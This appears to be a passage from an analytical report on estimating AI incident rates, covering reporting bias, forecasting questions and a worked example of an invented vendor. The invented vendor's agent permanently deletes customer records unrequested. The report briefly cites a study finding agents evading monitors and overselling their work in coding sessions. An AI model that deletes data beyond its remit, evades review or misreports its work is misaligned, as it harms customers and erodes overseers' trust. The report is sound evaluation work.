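*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares incidents with use across the industry. Its incident index averages four series: generative-AI cases in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's disclosures, Anthropic's disclosures, and lawsuits. The company disclosures cover content moderation, banned accounts, and reports of child exploitation. The usage index combines Gemini and ChatGPT users, ChatGPT messages, the volume of text models process, and business spending on model access, which counts twice.

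From 2023 to 2025, the incident index roughly doubled each year, while the usage index grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. The size of the fall depends heavily on which series the analyst compares:

| Incidents | Use | Period | Change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full incident index | Full usage index | 2023–2025 | −80% |
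| AI Incident Database | Business spending | 2023–2025 | −91% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending | 2023–2025 | −88% |
| OpenAI's disclosures | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | −12.5% |

The OpenAI comparison is the only one in which both figures come from the same provider. It shows by far the smallest fall, although it covers only one year. The paper suggests that better detection may have hidden a larger improvement.

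The researchers recalculated the result leaving out each series in turn, then each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions and rose only when they left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. They attribute that rise partly to missing company data for 2023. The result therefore rarely depends on one or two series, but these checks can't detect a bias that affects most of the series.

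The authors acknowledge such biases. As AI mishaps become less newsworthy, fewer are reported, which would exaggerate the improvement. So would models that write out long reasoning, because they process more text for each task and inflate the measure of use. Better detection by companies makes the improvement look smaller. The authors also argue that their result is conservative because it includes harms that companies prevented. But each series is measured relative to its own 2023 level, so this is true only if prevented harms grew faster than actual ones.

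The index would show a false improvement if the chance of recording an incident had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. A drop that large across news reports, company disclosures and lawsuits seems unlikely, so some of the decline is probably real. But the index is weak evidence about the reliability of agents, because it mostly measures consumer use and many of its "incidents", such as banned accounts, reflect users' actions rather than AI failures.

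It also leaves out severity. The same paper reports signs that the worst incidents are causing larger losses. If the average loss per incident had risen more than fivefold, the expected loss per unit of use would have increased even though incidents per unit of use fell by 80%.

### How to spot a change in reporting

Comparing serious failures with minor ones can reveal a change in reporting, because people are usually more likely to report serious failures already. Suppose an agent's use stays level while reports of minor failures rise from 200 to 600 a year and reports of permanent data loss rise from 40 to 42. Most likely, people have started reporting more of the minor failures. If both counts had tripled, a higher failure rate would be more plausible.

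This comparison works only if there are enough serious failures to show a trend and most of them were already being reported. An update might also cause more minor failures without affecting serious ones, so the analyst should check whether the additional reports describe a new kind of mistake.

A sudden jump on the date a rule begins also suggests a reporting change, since use normally grows more gradually. A new model released that month could produce the same jump, so a comparison group that the rule doesn't cover helps. Suppose a law requires only large developers to report failures. Their monthly reports rise from 20 to 50, while small developers' reports rise from 10 to 11, matching the 10% growth in use of both groups' systems. Without the law, large developers would probably have had about 22 reports, so the law seems to have multiplied their reporting by about 2.3. That conclusion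 would be wrong if the large developers had released a faulty model at the same time.

When a company improves its monitoring, it can run the new monitor on old logs. Suppose the old monitor found 100 failures in a million sessions in January, and the new one finds 300 in a million similar sessions in June. If the new monitor also finds 290 in the January sessions, nearly all the apparent increase comes from better detection. If it finds only 110, the agent's failure rate has probably risen.

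## How do these steps combine in one forecast?

A forecaster first has to decide whether to forecast the number of failures that will happen or the number that people will report. One can rise while the other falls, but published forecasting questions often don't distinguish between them.

### Reported failures and actual failures

Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) is a public forecasting question about how many incidents and hazards in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology "will occur" from February to May 2026, "according to the OECD". The answer is the total on the OECD monitor's chart, although "will occur" suggests a count of actual failures. That total excludes any failure that journalists don't notice, even a chatbot giving a thousand patients bad advice.

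The monitor showed 59 entries for those months in 2024 and 103 in 2025. Another year of growth at that rate would give about 180, but in an early forecast the site's users gave only a 2% chance to a total of 165 or more and a 72.5% chance to a total of 105 to 134. To improve on this forecast, a forecaster would study news coverage and the monitor's methods more than medicine. Language models have classified the monitor's events since November 2024, and the OECD has been relabelling older entries to match, so some of the growth may come from the change of method. The OECD says its models analyse about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep around ten, though the same page also gives an average of 30 a day. If they keep ten, wrongly accepting one in a hundred of the rest would about double the count.

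A more precise question would follow the method of Mengesha and colleagues and name the people at risk, their exposure, the harmful event and the period. For example, among US patients whose mammograms an AI system reads, how many each year have a cancer that the system misses? The answer would count actual failures, but nobody could find it without following up the patients. Question writers have good reason to use databases, because anyone can look up the answer.

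Even a forecast question about a database total needs to specify the date on which the total will be read. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its counts for past years, so a question about 2026 could have one answer in January 2027 and a higher one in June.

The same confusion can affect expert surveys. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises one result as cybercrime losses roughly 52% higher in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. But the forecasts behind it, $70 billion and $46 billion, are for losses *reported to the FBI*. Actual losses would differ by 52% only if victims reported the same share of them in both cases. If rapid progress led to convincing deepfakes that left more victims unaware of the fraud,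 and this made the reported share a fifth lower, actual losses would be about 90% higher.

In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% probability that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Here the two kinds of forecast are nearly the same, because an event that large would almost certainly be reported, although people might still dispute whether AI caused it.

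Rules about cause can also make a question's answer differ from what happened. A prediction-market question, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, counts a cybersecurity incident only if AI is the confirmed direct cause. A break-in by an AI agent would not count if investigators never traced it to the agent.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. A forecast of those filings has to predict both how often incidents happen and how often developers will notice them and decide that they meet the legal definition.

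### An invented vendor

A hypothetical vendor sells an agent that maintains companies' customer records, and defines a severe failure as the permanent loss of records that nobody asked the agent to delete. Customers have reported eight such failures in 400,000 sessions, or 20 per million. The vendor advertises a rate below 1 in 10,000 sessions (100 per million). A cautious buyer would accept any rate below 1 in 1,000 (1,000 per million).

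Both claims look safe only if the buyer ignores the failures the vendor missed. Suppose the buyer thinks customers noticed and reported between 5% and 40% of failures. The lower figure is close to the typical reporting rate for drug side effects, and the upper one matches the share of damage-only crashes that reach US police records. The failure rate is then between 50 and 400 per million.

Better reporting is possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. At that level of reporting, the vendor's rate would be only 22 per million. But the regulator receives those reports through one central system and at least ten others, while this vendor has only a support desk.

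The range also depends on the definition of failure, and the vendor's leaves out deletions that customers reversed from a backup. If including them doubles the number of failures, the range becomes 100 to 800 per million.

Chance adds more uncertainty, because a count of eight has a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 15.8. Even with complete reporting, the rate could be from 9 to 39 per million. The estimate is about 22 per million if every assumption is favourable and about 1,580 if every one is unfavourable. The true rate is unlikely to be near either end, because several independent errors would all have to be large and in the same direction.

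A more realistic range comes from the uncertainty factors that Mengesha and colleagues use. Suppose the buyer is 95% sure that the reporting probability lies between 5% and 40%. On a logarithmic scale the middle of that range is about 14%, and the ends are a factor of 2.8 away from it. The factor for chance is about 2.1. If the two errors are independent, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

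> (ln combined factor)² = (ln 2.8)² + (ln 2.1)²

The combined factor is about 3.6. Dividing 20 per million by 14% gives a central estimate of about 141, and the results under each definition are:

| Definition | Central estimate per million | 95% interval | Chance the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Chance it is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent losses only | 141 | 39 to 510 | Over 99% | 30% |
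| Recovered deletions included | 283 | 78 to 1,020 | 97% | 6% |

A simple check supports the same view. Ignoring chance, the rate is below 1 in 10,000 only if customers reported at least 20% of permanent losses or, under the wider definition, at least 40% of all unrequested deletions. The vendor has offered no evidence that reporting was this complete, so its advertised claim could be true, but the record doesn't establish it.

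The buyer's weaker claim, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, holds unless customers reported less than 2% of permanent losses, or less than 4% under the wider definition. The claim is therefore probable, but the probabilities in the table overstate how sure the buyer should be, because the 5% lower limit is itself a judgement. If the buyer assumes a 10% chance that the reporting probability is only 1%, the probability of the claim falls to about 90% under the vendor's definition and 88% under the wider one.

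Direct measurements give another reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues found a 1.9% rate of severe monitor evasion in public coding sessions, about a thousand times the invented vendor's reported rate. The two rates aren't comparable, because evading a review is a different failure from losing customer records. But a buyer who also counted that kind of misconduct as severe would have no good reason to assume a rate below 1 in 1,000.

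### Forecasting the next 400,000 sessions

The same record gives two very different forecasts. If use and reporting stay the same, the vendor should expect about eight more reports in the next 400,000 sessions, with a 95% range of about 2 to 18. The forecaster doesn't need to know the reporting probability for this forecast, because the old count already reflects it.

About 57 permanent losses will actually happen, with a range of roughly 16 to 205. A forecast of eight reports could be exactly right and still mislead a customer who wanted to know how many losses to expect.

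If the vendor installs a monitor that raises the share of losses it detects from 14% to 40%, it should expect about 23 reports instead of eight, even though the agent is no less reliable. A forecast therefore has to allow for planned changes in detection if it predicts reports rather than actual failures.

### Which uncertainty matters most?

The buyer can rank the uncertainties by changing one at a time and comparing the highest resulting estimate with the lowest:

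| Uncertainty | Range considered | Highest estimate ÷ lowest | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures reported | 5% to 40% | 8 | An audit of sessions nobody flagged |
| Chance | 3.5 to 15.8 for a count of eight | 4.5 | More sessions |
| Definition | With or without recovered deletions | 2 | Reading the vendor's counting rules |

The definition comes last but is the easiest to settle, since one email to the vendor may be enough. The buyer should settle it first and then keep to it, because averaging rates based on two different definitions gives a number that isn't the rate under either one.

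The ranking could change if the failures came in clusters. Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's disengagements had twice the variation of independent events. If the same were true here, the eight failures would contain about as much information as four independent ones. The highest estimate would then be about nine times the lowest, so chance would matter slightly more than reporting. The buyer should ask whether several of the eight failures followed the same update or happened to the same customer.

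A record ten times as long would help surprisingly little, narrowing the 95% interval only from 39–510 to about 49–410 per million.

An audit sample would help much more. Suppose reviewers check 50,000 random unflagged sessions and find six permanent losses. That implies about 48 missed losses in the whole record, for a total of 56. The estimated rate is 140 per million, almost the same as before, but the interval is now about 64 to 281. This rules out a rate as high as 1 in 1,000 under the vendor's definition, if the reviewers recognise the failures they see. The advertised rate of below 1 in 10,000 remains doubtful.

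The size of the audit should depend on the claim. An audit of about 3,100 sessions that found no failures would be enough to support a rate below 1 in 1,000, because the rule of three would then limit missed losses to about 970 per million. If the central estimate is right, an audit of that size has a 69% chance of finding none. Supporting the advertised rate would take about 37,500 sessions without a failure, which has only about a 1% chance of happening at the central estimate. A vendor that believes its advertised rate should expect better odds, so refusing to run the larger audit would be some evidence against the claim, though cost or privacy might also explain the refusal.

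Records from similar agents could also narrow the range, if the buyer first corrects them for missing reports and decides in advance how much weight to give them. For this vendor, they would be most useful if they came with their own audits, because the buyer is most uncertain about reporting.

### What a reliability claim should state

A buyer should not have to reconstruct all this from an advertisement. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect deployment data to a claim about a system. They recommend starting with the claim and then deciding what evidence it needs, instead of starting with whatever data happen to exist. Pan and colleagues offer a similar document called a reliability case, and fill one in for California's driverless-car tests. For an AI agent, the minimum is six items, shown here for the invented vendor:

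| Item | What the vendor could write |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | Permanent loss of customer records that nobody asked the agent to delete. We exclude deletions reversed from a backup. |
| Exposure | 400,000 sessions in which the agent had permission to delete records. |
| System version | One version from January to June, with no change to the model, prompt or tools. |
| Conditions of use | Retail companies. Nobody approved deletions in advance. |
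| How failures were found | Customers' reports. We have not audited unflagged sessions. |
| Who could withhold them | Customers may not report losses. Our support team decides which reports count, and no outsider has seen the logs. |

The definition should specify whether honest mistakes count. Zhang and colleagues' judge did not treat overselling as severe if the agent had some real basis for its mistaken belief and the only concern was how flagrant the overselling was. That is sensible in a study of misconduct, but a customer who loses records is harmed whatever the agent believed.

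The vendor needs to plan how it will measure exposure before launch. Lin and colleagues warn that information about exposure and operating conditions may be impossible to recover later. If the vendor never logged which sessions had permission to delete records, it cannot work out afterwards how many sessions to count.

The claim should include the version it covers, because older data can make a recent problem harder to see. If five of the eight losses came in the 100,000 sessions since an update, the current version's reported rate is 50 per million, not the overall 20. The claim should also list the changes that would make it out of date.

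Lin and colleagues describe a problem that affects the last item in the table. The company that runs a system usually has the best evidence about its failures, but it also has an interest in the result. They recommend openness about the company's methods, outside audits, and controlled access to the data. They don't recommend excluding the company, because outsiders often can't do a good evaluation without its data.

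Employees can also fail to report failures. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching safety lessons and holding people responsible, because the threat of penalties discourages reports. If this vendor cut its engineers' bonuses after every lost record, a low count might mean only that the engineers had stopped logging losses.
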